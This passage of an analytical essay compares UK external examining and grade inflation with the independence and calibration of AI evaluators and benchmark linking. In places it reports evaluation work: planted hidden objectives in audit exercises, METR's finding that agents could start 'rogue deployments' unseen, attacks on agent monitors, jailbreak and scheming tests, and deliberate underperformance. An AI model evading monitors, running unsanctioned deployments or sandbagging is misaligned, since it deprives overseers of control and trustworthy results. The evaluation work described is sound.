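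The three teams that found it could all examine the model's internal workings and its training data. The fourth team failed, and it could only send the model prompts and read the replies, as a customer would. We can't be sure that limited access caused the failure, because only one team worked that way, but the result fits the evaluators' argument that they need to see more than the finished product.

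A planted flaw provides the known correct answer that the historians' exercise lacked. If all four teams in Anthropic's experiment had agreed that the model was harmless, the organisers would have known they were wrong. To measure false alarms as well, an organiser also needs models without planted flaws. Suppose five of ten models have a flaw. An auditor who flags nine of them, including all five flawed ones, has detected every flaw but wrongly flagged four of the five sound models. Another auditor who flags only four models, all of them flawed, has missed one flaw and raised no false alarms. Anthropic's experiment used a single flawed model, so it could measure detection but not false alarms.

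An auditor who finds planted flaws may still miss natural ones. The people who plant a flaw decide how well to hide it, and their training method may leave traces that an accidental flaw would not. The known answer also covers only whether the model has a hidden objective, not whether that objective is dangerous enough to delay a release. On the second question, evaluators are in much the same position as the historians and need to compare their standards with each other's.

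### A workable exercise for AI evaluators

An exercise could combine planted flaws with social moderation. It might run like this:

1. A coordinator who doesn't compete for evaluation work prepares eight versions of an openly available model. Some have planted flaws, and the evaluators don't know how many.
2. Every evaluator scores the same 100 records of model behaviour alone, without seeing anyone else's verdict or an automated score.
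3. Each team tests all eight models in its own way, with equal time, access and computing power. For each model it submits a capability score with a margin of error, says whether it suspects a flaw, and judges whether the model crosses a threshold that the coordinator has written.
4. The coordinator circulates all the answers and reasons without names.
5. Teams exchange code and logs and rerun each other's tests, to find technical errors like those in the 2024 pilot.
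6. They discuss what still divides them and submit final verdicts. The coordinator reveals the planted flaws only after that, and publishes the first and final answers with a list of unresolved disagreements.
7. Six months later, they repeat the exercise with new models. Some teams skip the discussion in the first round, to serve as a comparison group.

Comparing steps 2 and 3 shows where disagreement comes from. Suppose teams' scores have a standard deviation of 3 points when they all score the same records, and 5 points when each runs its own tests. If the two sources of variation are independent, elicitation and other differences in testing account for a variance of 5² − 3² = 16, or a standard deviation of 4 points. In that case, agreeing on better scoring rules would remove less of the disagreement than agreeing on how much effort to put into elicitation.

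Advance HE recommends at least 12 participants for a calibration event. The field may have fewer than 12 suitable organisations, but each could send two or three people to score the records separately in step 2. The threshold in step 3 should come with worked examples. The teams should first check that their tests could reveal whether a model crosses it, as the accountants learned to do with assignments.

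Evaluators can run the exercise on openly available models without any developer's permission, but these models lag behind the best private ones. Evaluators who agree about a weaker model may disagree about a stronger one that is better at hiding its abilities or recognising a test. A developer could help by contributing an older internal model under confidentiality terms.

Funding these exercises would be easier than sustaining them. The British project struggled because participation was voluntary, and AI evaluators may also be reluctant to volunteer because they are busy and missing a planted flaw could damage their reputations. Advance HE suggested that universities treat calibration as desirable when appointing examiners. AI developers and governments could do the same when choosing evaluators. They could also ask for results from the past year, since the Australian reviewers' standards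 had begun to slip within weeks.

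## Independence: who chooses, pays and informs the examiner

Examiners can learn a common standard through calibration, but they may still hesitate to apply it to people they don't want to offend. Universities and AI developers both choose their examiners and have considerable influence over what those examiners see.

An examiner is independent in fact if nobody with a stake in the verdict has influenced it, and independent in appearance if a well-informed outsider would have no good reason to suspect such influence. A historian who examines a department run by her sister may judge it fairly, but nobody reading her report could be sure of that. Another historian, with no visible tie to the department, may be hoping for a job there. Rules can deal with family ties much more easily than with private hopes. Under UKSCQA's principles, universities should avoid both actual and perceived conflicts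 of interest, and examiners should declare any conflict or stay away where others might perceive one.

Four features of an examiner's position can threaten independence:

- the examined body chooses the examiner;
- the examined body pays the examiner;
- the examined body controls what the examiner sees and may publish;
- the two sides are peers, who may need favours from each other later.

### Choosing the examiner

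UKSCQA's principles also warn universities against repeated terms of office, but set no time limits. The national criteria that QAA adopted after the Finch Report are more exact. QAA's code no longer contains them, but many universities still use them. An examiner normally serves four years and can't return for another five. Former staff and students of the university must also wait five years before examining there. An examiner's successor can't be a colleague from the same department.

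These rules exclude people who are too close to the department, but the department can still choose among everyone else. Suppose five historians would honestly give a batch of essays average marks of 54, 57, 60, 63 and 66, and the discipline as a whole would give 60. If the university drew its examiner by lot, the examiner's mark would average 60. Now suppose the department considers two of the five, taken at random, and picks the more lenient. There are ten possible pairs. The higher mark is 66 in four of them, 63 in three, 60 in two and 57 in one, so the average is:

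(4 × 66 + 3 × 63 + 2 × 60 + 1 × 57) / 10 = 63

Even if the department could identify the more lenient candidate only half the time, and otherwise tossed a coin, the average would be 61.5. Every examiner in this example reports what they think, so a rule against gifts would change nothing. A term limit wouldn't help either, because the department chooses the same way every four years.

A department can have this effect without looking for leniency. It may invite someone whose views seem sensible, which tends to mean someone who shares the department's own. Sue Rivers, writing for Wonkhe about nine years ago, noted that critics had called the appointment of familiar people a "chumocracy". When she advertised her own availability on the specialist mailing list, one member complained that she was treating the list like a dating app for academics.

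Russell Group universities disproportionately appoint external examiners from one another, according to the Higher Education Academy's 2015 data. Of the 520 examiners whose home and appointing institutions the Academy could match, 16% worked at Russell Group universities, but they held 31% of the posts at other Russell Group universities. Some of this is unavoidable, since a few subjects are taught mostly in one kind of university. It may also do little harm to standards, because the Degree Standards Project found that differences between markers didn't generally depend on the type of university they came from. The greater danger is probably that universities choose examiners whose marking they already know, and the Academy's figures don't measure how often that happens.

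In the same survey, 13% of examiners said they had experienced pressure "not to rock the boat" over academic standards, and 85% said they had not. Many examiners hold several posts over a career, so the share of appointments that involve pressure may be well below 13%. But we can learn little from these figures about selection, which works without pressure. Nobody needs to pressure the historian who would have given the essays 66. The survey covered serving examiners, so it may have missed people who quit after a dispute.

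AI developers have far fewer evaluators to choose from, which limits how far they can shop around for a lenient one. But they can often do without an outside evaluator, an option UK universities have so far not taken up. In METR's early 2026 pilot with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, companies could see their results before deciding whether to stay. METR wrote a private report for each participant, which then approved the non-public information that METR could disclose. Until a company gave that approval, it could leave the pilot without any public announcement. The four named companies stayed, but readers can't tell whether a fifth joined, disliked its private report and left. A UK university would find it harder to withhold an unwelcome report, since 86% of quality officers in 2015 said that students could read examiners' reports in full.

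METR reached a worrying conclusion even though the companies had the right to leave. It judged that AI agents inside the companies plausibly had the means, motive and opportunity to start small "rogue deployments", in which agents run without humans' knowledge or permission. It thought the agents couldn't yet make these highly robust against the companies' countermeasures. This is some evidence that an evaluator can depend on companies' consent and still publish bad news about the industry as a whole, though publishing bad news about one named company is a harder test.

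### Paying the examiner

A British university pays its external examiner directly, and the fee doesn't depend on the verdict. The fee is also too small to attract many people to the job. Over half of the examiners who told the Higher Education Academy their main reason for doing the job said they wanted to see how other courses worked and bring good ideas back to their own. Examiners mentioned money only among the minor reasons.

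Low pay does harm mainly by discouraging thorough work. One quality officer complained that examiners get "small sums to do a rushed job", and 51% of examiners said their own university gave them no time for external examining. A higher fee might buy more careful reading, but it would also give an examiner more to lose by annoying the department. Rivers proposed published national fee scales based on the volume and difficulty of the work. These would help with both problems, because universities could pay examiners properly but could not pay their favourites more.

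Among AI evaluators, METR has gone furthest in avoiding developers' money. Donations provide most of its funding, with some support from the UK's AI Security Institute and a small contract with the European AI Office. It has accepted no funding from AI companies, and now also refuses donations from employees of frontier developers. METR's founder, Beth Barnes, wrote earlier in *ElizabethBarnes's Quick takes* that it was open to gifts from individual employees, as long as they weren't senior decision-makers and supplied less than half of its funding. METR can now afford to be stricter, having raised commitments of around $71 million in the six months to August 2026, according to its *Updates*.

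Refusing cash from developers removes only part of METR's dependence on them. They still give it a large supply of free tokens, the units of text by which they normally charge for using their models. METR uses these for research and engineering as well as for evaluations. A developer could make METR's work more expensive by withdrawing the tokens, and could make some of it impossible by withdrawing access to unreleased models.

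Other evaluators do take money from the companies they assess. In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) found that evaluators rely on developers' goodwill for access and sometimes for funding. They argue that payment must not depend on the result, but that this isn't enough, because an auditor may still believe future work or access depends on a favourable finding. They cite Enron and Wirecard, which collapsed after their auditors missed or tolerated fraud, as a warning about auditors who get most of their revenue from a few large clients.

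Auditing rules in other fields typically treat a client as a threat to independence once it supplies 10% or 15% of a firm's annual fees. Frontier AI has too few developers for such a limit to work easily. An auditor with five clients paying equal fees would get 20% of its fees from each, and would need at least seven to stay below 15%. Brundage and colleagues accept that the limit may have to be higher in AI, unless auditors also find clients elsewhere. They wanted progress by the end of 2026 on ways of paying auditors that don't rely on the audited company.

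Donations have drawbacks too. Tech Policy Press' *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General Purpose AI* describes philanthropic money as unpredictable and insufficient. People who donate because they fear an AI catastrophe may also prefer alarming reports to reassuring ones, so an evaluator that depends on them could become overly severe. That would be less dangerous than leniency, but it would still make the verdict less reliable.

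### Controlling what the examiner sees

In external examining, the department usually assembles the sample of scripts. If 30 of the 300 essays on a module have marks that are far too high, a random sample of 30 has about a 4% chance of missing them all. A department that picks the sample could miss them every time, even without meaning to. For example, a busy tutor might send the essays that a second marker has already read, which are most likely to have sound marks.

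The UK rules are weakest on this threat. UKSCQA's principles state that examiners need data on student achievement and the university's policies and marking criteria, but don't give examiners the right to choose which scripts they read. An examiner who has the full list of marks and can ask for any script is much harder to mislead, and granting that right would cost a university almost nothing.

Limited access is a bigger problem for an AI evaluator than for an external examiner, because a developer can withhold a whole model as well as a few awkward results. According to Brundage and colleagues, each evaluator negotiates its own confidential contract, and developers can strongly influence the timing, scope and publication of the work. Some of the documents that developers publish with their models don't name the outside evaluators, so readers can't check who paid them or what they were allowed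 to see.

METR has been unusually open about how this affected its pilot. The four companies had no right to approve the public report, which was an improvement on earlier arrangements, but they could remove or anonymise any non-public information about themselves. METR mentioned a redaction only if it thought the missing material was highly relevant to its conclusions about risk, so readers were not told when some interesting supporting detail was removed. METR sent the companies a draft a week before publication and made minor edits in response to their comments.

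METR also admits that its need for good working relationships affected its decisions. It objected to redactions only when it thought it had a fairly strong case. It sometimes left out an unflattering claim because the claim was neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant. Most careful authors would cut such a claim anyway, but METR might have kept an equally weak claim that flattered a company, and outsiders can't check whether it did. METR stands by its conclusions, and its candour makes that easier to believe, but the conflict of interest remains.

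Secrecy also limits who inside the evaluator can check its work. METR's *How we protect confidential information* (2026) describes six levels of confidentiality. At the most restricted end, only the researchers directly involved know about an unreleased model, and they discuss it under a codename. Developers have good reasons to want this secrecy. METR disclosed in August 2026 that attackers had stolen one of its access keys for public models and later probed its systems, though it believes they reached nothing sensitive. But a researcher who doubts a finding about a codenamed model can consult only a few colleagues, who probably worked on the same project.

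If a client withholds important evidence without a good reason, financial auditors have a partial remedy, which is to qualify their opinion or decline to give one. Brundage and colleagues want AI auditors to draw adverse conclusions in the same way, with a fair process for settling disputes. They also want auditors to run tests in secure environments that the developer can't watch, so that the developer can't train its next model to pass them.

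### Peers who need each other

If a historian at University A examines University B while a historian at B examines A, each has a reason to be lenient with the other, so the UK principles warn against reciprocal appointments. A longer loop, in which A examines B, B examines C and C examines A, would satisfy a ban on direct swaps, and with more than 10,000 examiners in the country, nobody is likely to notice it.

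Much of the reciprocity in external examining is less exact than this. A 2006 study by Hannan and Silver, cited by the Higher Education Academy, found that examiners valued the role for reciprocity and for what they learned about other departments. Examining elsewhere can also help an academic's case for promotion. An examiner who expects to meet the department's staff again on appointment panels and grant committees has a reason to soften criticism.

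When the Academy asked examiners to whom they owed their primary duty, the most common answer was students (32%), but 22% chose the academic staff on the course, whose marking they were there to check. About a third of examiners (34%) saw a risk of an unsuitably "cosy" relationship between examiners and staff. The review gives the share of quality officers who saw this risk as 38% in one paragraph and 30% in the next. In their written comments, far more examiners rejected the idea than accepted it, and several felt insulted by the question. Those who rejected it may be right about their own conduct, but people are poor judges of how friendship affects them.

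The argument for using peers as examiners is that nobody else can do the job. An outsider to history departments would have no reason to be lenient, but might miss problems. In the Academy's survey, 89% of examiners and 94% of quality officers thought peer evaluation was appropriate. Quality officers also warned that small specialist subjects struggle to find examiners, especially where academics do much of their research together. A strict ban on professional ties could leave such a subject without a qualified examiner.

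AI evaluators and developers draw on the same small group of experts, although the organisations don't usually swap roles. *Frontier AI Auditing* comes from that group. Its lead author, Miles Brundage, works at AVERI, which former OpenAI staff founded to set standards for AI audits, according to *Toward Consistent Auditing of AI*. People also have strong financial reasons to move from evaluators to developers. Barnes wrote that soaring pay at AI companies was making it harder for METR to recruit. An evaluator's employee who might want one of those jobs has a reason to avoid antagonising AI companies, even if the evaluator takes no money from the industry.

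Brundage and colleagues recommend cooling-off periods in both directions and a public register of auditors' affiliations and financial stakes. Lead auditors shouldn't own shares in a company they audit, which can be difficult for former employees of private companies, who may not be able to sell quickly. Brundage and colleagues concede that a long cooling-off period could exclude too many of the few people who understand the technology, and suggest that recent employees could instead work on narrow technical questions under someone else's direction. Several of Brundage's co-authors work for METR, Apollo Research or Transluce, so evaluators are asking for stricter rules on themselves, though strict rules may also benefit established evaluators by keeping newcomers out.

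METR's role as an adviser creates a further conflict. In the 1980s, the Council for National Academic Awards advised that external examiners should stay out of designing, approving and reviewing courses. Someone who helped to design a course may be slow to see its faults, although the Lindop Report had seen no real danger in combining examining with general academic advice. METR devised an early version of the idea behind developers' safety frameworks, that safeguards should grow with measured capabilities. Its *November 2025 progress report* (2025) describes it as still helping companies to develop these policies. It now reviews whether a company has met the thresholds in such a policy. This needn't make METR lenient towards a company that breaks its own rules, but METR may not be the best judge of whether the whole approach is sound.

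As in universities, closeness also gives evaluators access that a stranger wouldn't get. In 2026 a METR employee spent three weeks attacking some of the systems Anthropic uses to monitor its own AI agents. Later, one person each from METR and Redwood Research, an AI safety nonprofit, did the same at OpenAI. METR reports that both exercises found new vulnerabilities. It's hard to imagine either company giving this access to someone it didn't trust, and the evaluators used that trust to find faults and make them public.

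### When Anthropic and OpenAI tested each other

The closest AI has come to a reciprocal appointment was in June and July 2025, when Anthropic and OpenAI tested each other's models. They published their findings simultaneously in late August. Each company ran its internal safety tests on models the other had already released publicly. OpenAI (2025) tested Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 and compared them with four of its own models, including the reasoning models o3 and o4-mini. Both companies relaxed some of the safeguards around their models to keep them from interfering with the tests. OpenAI could also read some of the Claude models' reasoning and published extracts.

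| OpenAI's test | Result for the Claude models |
|---|---|
| Obeying the developer's instructions over a user's | Strong; slightly better than o3 when the two conflicted |
| Resisting "jailbreaks", prompts designed to get round a model's training | Generally weaker than o3 and o4-mini |
| Avoiding invented facts | Refused up to 70% of questions, but often wrong when they answered |
| Avoiding scheming | Sonnet 4 among the best, with o3; Opus 4 weaker when it reasoned first |

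Anthropic's half of the exercise also produced mixed results. *Findings from a Pilot Anthropic—OpenAI Alignment Evaluation Exercise*, which summarises them, reports that OpenAI's o3 behaved better than Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 on most measures. GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and o4-mini did worse than comparable Claude models, particularly by cooperating more with harmful requests. According to Techzine's *Anthropic and OpenAI publish joint alignment tests* (2025), this included giving detailed instructions for making drugs. None of the models seemed seriously misaligned.

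The exercise covered only released models, so neither company exposed its next product to a competitor. OpenAI launched GPT-5 in early August, after the testing but before publication, so it could say in its report that it had already reduced several of the weaknesses Anthropic had found. An external examiner who saw only last year's scripts would be in much the same position as Anthropic.

The scores don't support a simple ranking either, as OpenAI acknowledged. Each company knew its own models better and had made only small changes to its tests. One set of prompts OpenAI gave Claude came from testers who had looked for weaknesses in OpenAI's own models. Claude did well, but may have had other weaknesses that those prompts couldn't reveal. A developer's tests can also favour its own models if it has spent months training them to do better on similar problems. These biases work in opposite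 directions, and the published results don't show how large either was.

There is little sign that rivalry made the companies harsh. Anthropic published a result that put a competitor's model ahead of its own. After allowing for errors in an automated grader, OpenAI reported that Claude matched o3 in one of the jailbreaking scenarios. This looks fair, though two companies that had agreed to be polite might have done much the same.

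A simple model shows when two companies that evaluate each other do better by being gentle. Suppose a harsh report takes 10 points of public goodwill from the company that receives it and gives 4 to the company that writes it. If both are harsh, each loses 6 overall, and if both are gentle, neither gains or loses. In a single exchange, each company does better by being harsh, whatever the other does. But suppose there may be further rounds, and one harsh report would make both companies harsh from then on. A company that turns harsh then gains 4 once and loses 6 in every later round. Staying gentle is better whenever the chance of each further round is above 4/10, or in general above the writer's gain from a harsh report divided by the recipient's loss.

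A history department gains almost nothing from reporting harshly on another, because few applicants will hear about it. Even a small chance that the other department will later examine it therefore makes leniency attractive, which supports the UK's rule against reciprocal appointments. AI companies compete for the same customers and publish their findings, so they could gain much more from exposing a rival, and a tacit agreement to be lenient would be harder to keep. That gain would shrink, however, if bad news about one company made customers distrust them all. Brundage and colleagues draw this lesson from food safety, where one scandal can damage a whole industry for years.

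One pair of reports can't show which of these forces is stronger. A neutral body could find out more by rerunning both companies' tests and checking whether either had overlooked faults in the other's models. METR assessed four companies as a third party in its 2026 pilot, but it tried not to invite comparisons between them. Its readers therefore got no finding like Anthropic's that a competitor's model had behaved better than Anthropic's own.

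## Grade inflation and the problem of a standard that holds over time

Examiners who are independent and agree with one another can still miss a change that affects every university at once. If all history departments mark slightly more generously each year, none of them will look unusual compared with the others.

Grade inflation means higher grades for the same achievement, so rising grades alone don't establish it. A department that used to give firsts to 16% of its students and now gives them to 29% may have recruited stronger students, taught them better or lowered its standard. Only the last is inflation, and all three can happen together.

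### What happened to English degrees

The Office for Students' *Analysis of degree classifications over time* (2026) covers UK students who started full-time courses at 142 English universities and colleges. It compares the number of firsts they received with the number a statistical model predicts.

| Year of graduation | Firsts awarded | Firsts predicted | Gap (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
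| 2010–11 | 15.8% | 15.9% | −0.1 |
| 2014–15 | 23.2% | 17.0% | 6.2 |
| 2018–19 | 29.4% | 16.0% | 13.4 |
| 2020–21 | 37.7% | 15.8% | 21.9 |
| 2022–23 | 29.6% | 16.4% | 13.2 |
| 2023–24 | 28.8% | 17.7% | 11.1 |

The figures vary a little between editions. In 2022, the Office for Students' *Universities must not allow a ‘decade of grade inflation’* gave 15.7% for 2010–11 and 37.9% for 2020–21, based on 143 institutions.

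The predictions estimate how many firsts universities would have awarded if they had treated students as they did in 2010–11. A simplified version with two kinds of student shows the method. In 2010–11, 33.7% of students who entered with at least AAA at A-level (the main school-leaving exams) got a first, compared with 6.7% of those with DDD. Suppose these were the only students, and a third of them had the higher grades. The overall share of firsts would be 15.7%. If the better-qualified group then grew to 40% of students, the old rates would give:

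0.40 × 33.7% + 0.60 × 6.7% = 17.5%

The actual rates in 2023–24 were 45.0% and 23.9%, which would give 32.3% overall. The regulator calls the gap of 14.8 points unexplained attainment. Its real model uses individual students' records and takes account of their university, subject, entry qualifications, age and year of graduation.

For 2023–24 the real model predicts 17.7% firsts, which is 11.1 points below the 28.8% that universities awarded. That gap is 38.5% of the firsts awarded, which is why the Office for Students' *Proportion of first class degrees falls for third consecutive year* says the model can't explain "nearly 40 per cent" of them. Universities awarded 63% more firsts than the model predicts, not about 40% more, as Times Higher Education's *Rise in firsts at some English providers 'unexplained', warns OfS* (2026) reported. The unexplained firsts amount to about one graduate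 in nine, not 40% of all graduates, and the model can't identify which graduates they are.

### Objections to the model

Wonkhe's David Kernohan mocks the regulator for treating 2010–11 as "the perfect year". The regulator chose it because firsts began to rise by about two points a year from then, after much smaller increases. That is a good reason to start measuring there, but it doesn't show that standards in 2010–11 were right. If the regulator had measured from 2018–19, the gap would have shrunk by about 2.3 points, and the headline might have been that universities were becoming stricter. But the choice of year can't explain the earlier rise, because the gap grew every year from 2010–11 to 2020–21.

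Kernohan also objects that the model has few controls. The regulator dropped disability, ethnicity, sex and a measure of the student's neighbourhood, apparently because they explained little. The model also has no information on auditions or portfolios, which matter at arts-focused universities such as Goldsmiths, where the gap is among the largest. The objection is strong against ranking universities by their gaps but weaker against the national trend, because admission by portfolio could explain the rise in firsts only if it had become much more common or much better at finding talent.

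Results for single institutions are also unstable. Between 2022–23 and 2023–24, the gap for firsts grew by 11.3 points at one institution and shrank by 20.5 at another. Kernohan adds that the regulator removed the standard errors from its annex after a problem in calculating them, so readers can't easily tell which of these changes are noise. Paul Ashwin of Lancaster University told Times Higher Education that grade inflation is meaningful only at programme level, because that is where a standard applies.

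The model's most serious omission is improved teaching. At the University of Buckingham, firsts rose from 17% to 52% of degrees, and the model leaves 73% of the latest firsts unexplained. Buckingham credits its small-group teaching, which could be right, but teaching methods can explain a rise only if they have improved since 2010–11 or suit today's students better. The model can't test this because it contains no measure of teaching.

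The regulator now concedes most of this. It acknowledges that better teaching could account for the unexplained changes, and that its model can't allow for auditions, portfolios or universities' responses to the pandemic. In 2022 its interim chief executive also mentioned better teaching, but warned in the same statement against allowing a decade of unexplained grade inflation to become permanent.

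The gap between the actual share of firsts and the share the model predicts shrank by 2.1 percentage points between 2022–23 and 2023–24, but the actual share fell by only 0.8 points. Most of the improvement therefore came from a higher prediction, which may partly reflect inflated A-level grades. During the pandemic, teachers assessed A-level students in place of exams, and grades rose sharply. Students with these grades began graduating in 2022–23, and the model predicts more firsts for students with higher entry grades.

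Comparing subjects provides some evidence that the model can't. *Subject to change*, Pflanz's November 2026 report for the Higher Education Policy Institute, a think tank, found that the UK share of firsts and 2:1s rose by more than ten points between 2015 and 2025 in computing, creative arts and applied sciences. It rose by less than three points in highly quantitative sciences, which still rely heavily on in-person exams. Pflanz argues that better teaching can't fully explain such a difference. In some subjects, though, the rise may have corrected marking that was too harsh, since the subjects that rose most tended to start with fewer top degrees. The pattern makes some inflation likely but doesn't show how much.

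### What the figures say about examiners

External examiners were at work throughout the rise. If a substantial part of it was inflation, they failed to prevent it, but if students were achieving more, they were right to approve the higher marks. The regulator's data can't distinguish these cases, so they are not evidence that examiners became lenient. Part of the rise may also have come from classification algorithms, which most universities don't ask examiners to comment on.

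The share of firsts rose by 8.3 percentage points in two years during the pandemic and then fell by 8.9 in three, while external examining stayed much the same. Universities had adopted "no detriment" policies to protect students' results and later withdrew them. External examiners evidently don't keep national grades steady when universities' own policies raise or lower them.

They could hardly be expected to, because an examiner compares a department with others as they are now:

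apparent drift = department's drift − drift in the examiner's own standard

If marks for the same quality of work have risen by three points both at University A and in the external examiner's own department, the examiner will see no drift. The examiner would notice a department whose marks had risen by eight. External examining can therefore keep universities' standards close together while they all become more lenient. It may even spread leniency, if an examiner from a lenient department persuades a stricter one that its marks are too low.

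Slow drift is also too small to notice from year to year. If students' final averages follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of seven marks, raising the share of firsts from 15.8% to 28.8% takes an upward shift of about three marks. Over 13 years, this is about a quarter of a mark a year, or one mark over an examiner's four-year term. By comparison, the examiners in the 2015 marking experiment typically disagreed by two or three grade bands over a single piece of work.

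According to Universities UK (2022), some universities now ask external examiners to comment on degree standards over time. To do this properly, an examiner would need old work for comparison. A department could keep anonymous scripts from each year and have outsiders mark a mixture of old and new ones without knowing the dates. Syllabus changes would sometimes reveal the dates, but even an imperfect comparison would be more informative than the memory of an examiner appointed two years ago.

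### A test that stays the same

England's schools have a better way to check whether a standard holds over time. Each February and March, a sample of 16-year-olds takes the National Reference Test in English or maths, a few months before their GCSEs, the national exams at that age. A student's score doesn't count towards their own GCSE grade, and the questions stay secret so that later students can answer some of the same ones.

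*National Reference Test results digest 2026* (Burge and Benson, 2026) describes how the test compares students across years. Each subject has eight booklets, and every question appears in two of them, which links the booklets. Questions that recur from year to year link the years. Analysts can then place students from all ten years on one scale, even though no student answered every question.

In 2017, 19.9% of students achieved at least a grade 7 in GCSE maths. Analysts found the National Reference Test score that corresponded to this share, and in 2026, 23.9% of students reached it. Ofqual concluded in its *National Reference Test annual statement 2026* (2026) that attainment had improved, and it required exam boards to set lower boundaries for the upper maths grades than they otherwise would have. More students got high grades as a result, which Ofqual's *The 2026 National Reference Test*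 (2026) presents as maintaining the standard. The universities regulator has no comparable evidence to show whether unexplained firsts reflect higher attainment.

Ofqual still has to judge what the reference test results mean. Results usually improve in the first years of a new exam as teachers and students get used to it, and only 1.3 points of the four-point rise in maths came after 2019. Each year's estimate has a margin of about ±1.3 points, so Ofqual relied on a sustained trend and had declined to act on significant rises in 2024 and 2025. In English, the share reaching grade 4 was 66.1%, down from 69.9% in 2017. Ofqual judged that this wasn't yet a clear, sustained fall, although every estimate since 2022 has been between 65% and 67%. A critic could reasonably ask whether Ofqual is slower to act on falls than on rises.

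Even repeated questions can change in difficulty. In 2026 the analysts stopped using two English questions to link results between years, one because markers had applied a different standard and the other because recent news may have influenced students' answers. Students also reported making less effort than in 2017. Ofqual estimated that this explained part of the fall in English results, but not most of it.

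### Why AI scores from different years don't compare

AI benchmarks change much faster than school exams. According to Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, they tend to saturate within one to three years, meaning the best models score too close to the maximum for the test to distinguish between them. Questions also leak into the text developers use to train new models. A model may then recall an answer it couldn't have worked out, which is the nearest AI equivalent of grade inflation.

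Researchers respond by writing harder tests, and the scores fall. GPT-4, released in March 2023, scored 92% on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems. In August 2025, GPT-5 scored 25% on the private questions of FrontierMath, which are much harder. GPT-5 was better at maths than GPT-4, but the two percentages alone can't show how much better.

The remedy is to link the tests through models that took more than one. The Epoch Capabilities Index does this for 41 benchmarks. Epoch AI's *Methodology* gives the formula:

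expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−α(C − D)))

*C* is the model's capability and *D* is the benchmark's difficulty, both on the same scale. When they are equal, the expected score is 50%. The slope, α, determines how quickly scores rise with capability. Epoch AI gives the example of two equally difficult benchmarks with slopes of 0.08 and 0.21. To go from 20% to 80%, a model needs about 35 more points of capability on the first but only about 13 on the second.

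Suppose an old test and a new one both have a slope of 0.2. Model X takes both, scoring 90% on the old test and 10% on the new one. Rearranging the formula gives:

C − D = ln(score / (1 − score)) / α

Model X is therefore 11 points above the old test's difficulty and 11 below the new one's, which makes the new test 22 points harder. Later, Model Y takes only the new test and scores 50%. Its capability equals the new test's difficulty, so it is 11 points above Model X, even though 50% looks much worse than 90%. Nobody knows the slopes in advance, so Epoch AI estimates every capability, difficulty and slope together from many models' results. The units are arbitrary, and Epoch AI fixes them by setting Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150.

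How reliably two tests can be linked depends on the models that took both. If Model X had scored 1% on the new test, the scale would have placed the model 23 points below the test, but a score of 2% would have placed it only 19.5 points below. A single lucky answer could therefore shift the whole scale by several points. In the data Epoch AI published for GSM8K and a harder competition test, OTIS Mock AIME, five models took both, and none scored above 7% on the harder one. Benchmarks of intermediate difficulty have to provide most of the link between such tests. Epoch AI therefore includes a model only if at least four of its scores are between 10% and 90%.

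### Drift that linking can't remove

Linking doesn't correct for leaked questions. If Model X scored 90% on the old test but would have scored 80% without having seen some of the answers, the new test is about 18 points harder than the old one, not 22. Anyone using the inflated score would overestimate every later model's progress since the old test by about four points. Epoch AI acknowledges that developers can optimise for particular benchmarks and may report only flattering scores. It tries to limit these problems by running its own tests and using independent leaderboards.

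Differences in test conditions are another problem. *Frontier Lag* (2026), an audit of academic AI evaluations, notes that the index takes each model's best score on a benchmark across the settings tried. A model tested in ten settings has more chances of a high score than a model tested in one.

The National Reference Test's analysts could remove two faulty questions because they had results for each question. The index uses each benchmark's average score, which hides such problems. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025), the paper behind the index, uses averages because developers often don't publish results by question. It also says that a single number can't fully describe a model, since Claude models did better than predicted on a coding benchmark and worse on one that used images. *FrontierCS 2* (2026), a benchmark of computer science research tasks, adapts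 the method to individual tasks, though it treats their difficulty as too uncertain to use for ranking them.

These weaknesses matter most when someone uses the index to measure the speed of progress. Ho and colleagues found that the best models had improved almost twice as fast since spring 2024 as before. But when they ran their detection method on simulated data with no acceleration, it falsely detected one 38% of the time on average. The essay *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* also points out that researchers design benchmarks in response to existing models, so the apparent acceleration may partly come from the tests.

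Developers can also build private versions. According to a reference page titled *Epoch AI*, Anthropic adapted the index for internal use and added hundreds of benchmarks, mostly its own. The public and private data overlap too little for anyone to compare the two sets of scores directly. An outside evaluator who saw only Anthropic's scores could follow the company's progress but couldn't compare it with its competitors.

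### What a secret reference test for AI would need

Keeping questions secret is harder in AI than in schools. A student sees one booklet once, but a developer that runs the model on its own computers can record every question an evaluator sends. The evaluator would need a secure environment that the developer can't monitor, or at least an enforceable promise from the developer to delete the questions. The evaluator should also retire some questions each year and check whether any suddenly become easier relative to the rest, which may suggest a leak.

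The test would have to cover a much wider range of difficulty. In nine years, the share of students reaching the grade 7 standard in maths moved by four percentage points. GPT-4 scored 1% on OTIS Mock AIME, and less than two and a half years later GPT-5 scored 87%. A fixed set of questions would soon be useless, so the organisers would have to keep adding harder ones before the old ones saturated, and have enough models answer both old and new questions to link the scores.

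The organisers would also need to hold the test conditions steady, because better tools can raise a model's score without any change in the model. But a test of dangerous capabilities should use the best tools available. They could test each model twice, once in a fixed set-up to measure change over time and once with their best current elicitation methods to measure what it can do now. Whenever they updated the fixed set-up, they would test several models in both the old and new versions and use the difference in scores to link the old results to the new ones.

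AI evaluators can give new questions to an old model, as long as somebody has kept it, whereas a university department can't call back its graduates of 2011 to sit this year's paper. Openly available models are the easiest to keep, and a dozen of them, from weak to strong, could serve as permanent reference points. If their scores on a new set of questions didn't fit their known abilities, the evaluators would know that the fault was in the questions or the set-up, because the models hadn't changed.

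Effort would be harder to check. Ofqual surveys students about how hard they tried, but a model that deliberately underperforms can't be trusted to admit it. The organisers could retrain a copy of the model on similar tasks and see whether its score rises by more than the training should explain. That requires much deeper access than sending the model questions, and the developer would have to agree to it.

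## From marks to a degree, and from test results to a release decision

A history student's marks don't settle the class of their degree, even if every historian in the country would accept those marks. The university uses a classification algorithm to turn marks into a class, and it can change the algorithm without changing any marks. AI developers similarly turn test results into a decision about whether to release a model. In both cases, outsiders see much more of the marking or testing than of how the results become a decision.

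### One student, four results

A first starts at 70. Suppose a history student takes six modules of equal size in each of the last two years, and the first year doesn't count. The second-year marks are 50, 60, 62, 64, 66 and 70, which average 62. The final-year marks are 61, 68, 71, 73, 75 and 78, which average 71.

If both years count equally, the student's overall average is 66.5, a 2:1. If the second year counts for 20% and the final year for 80%, the average is:

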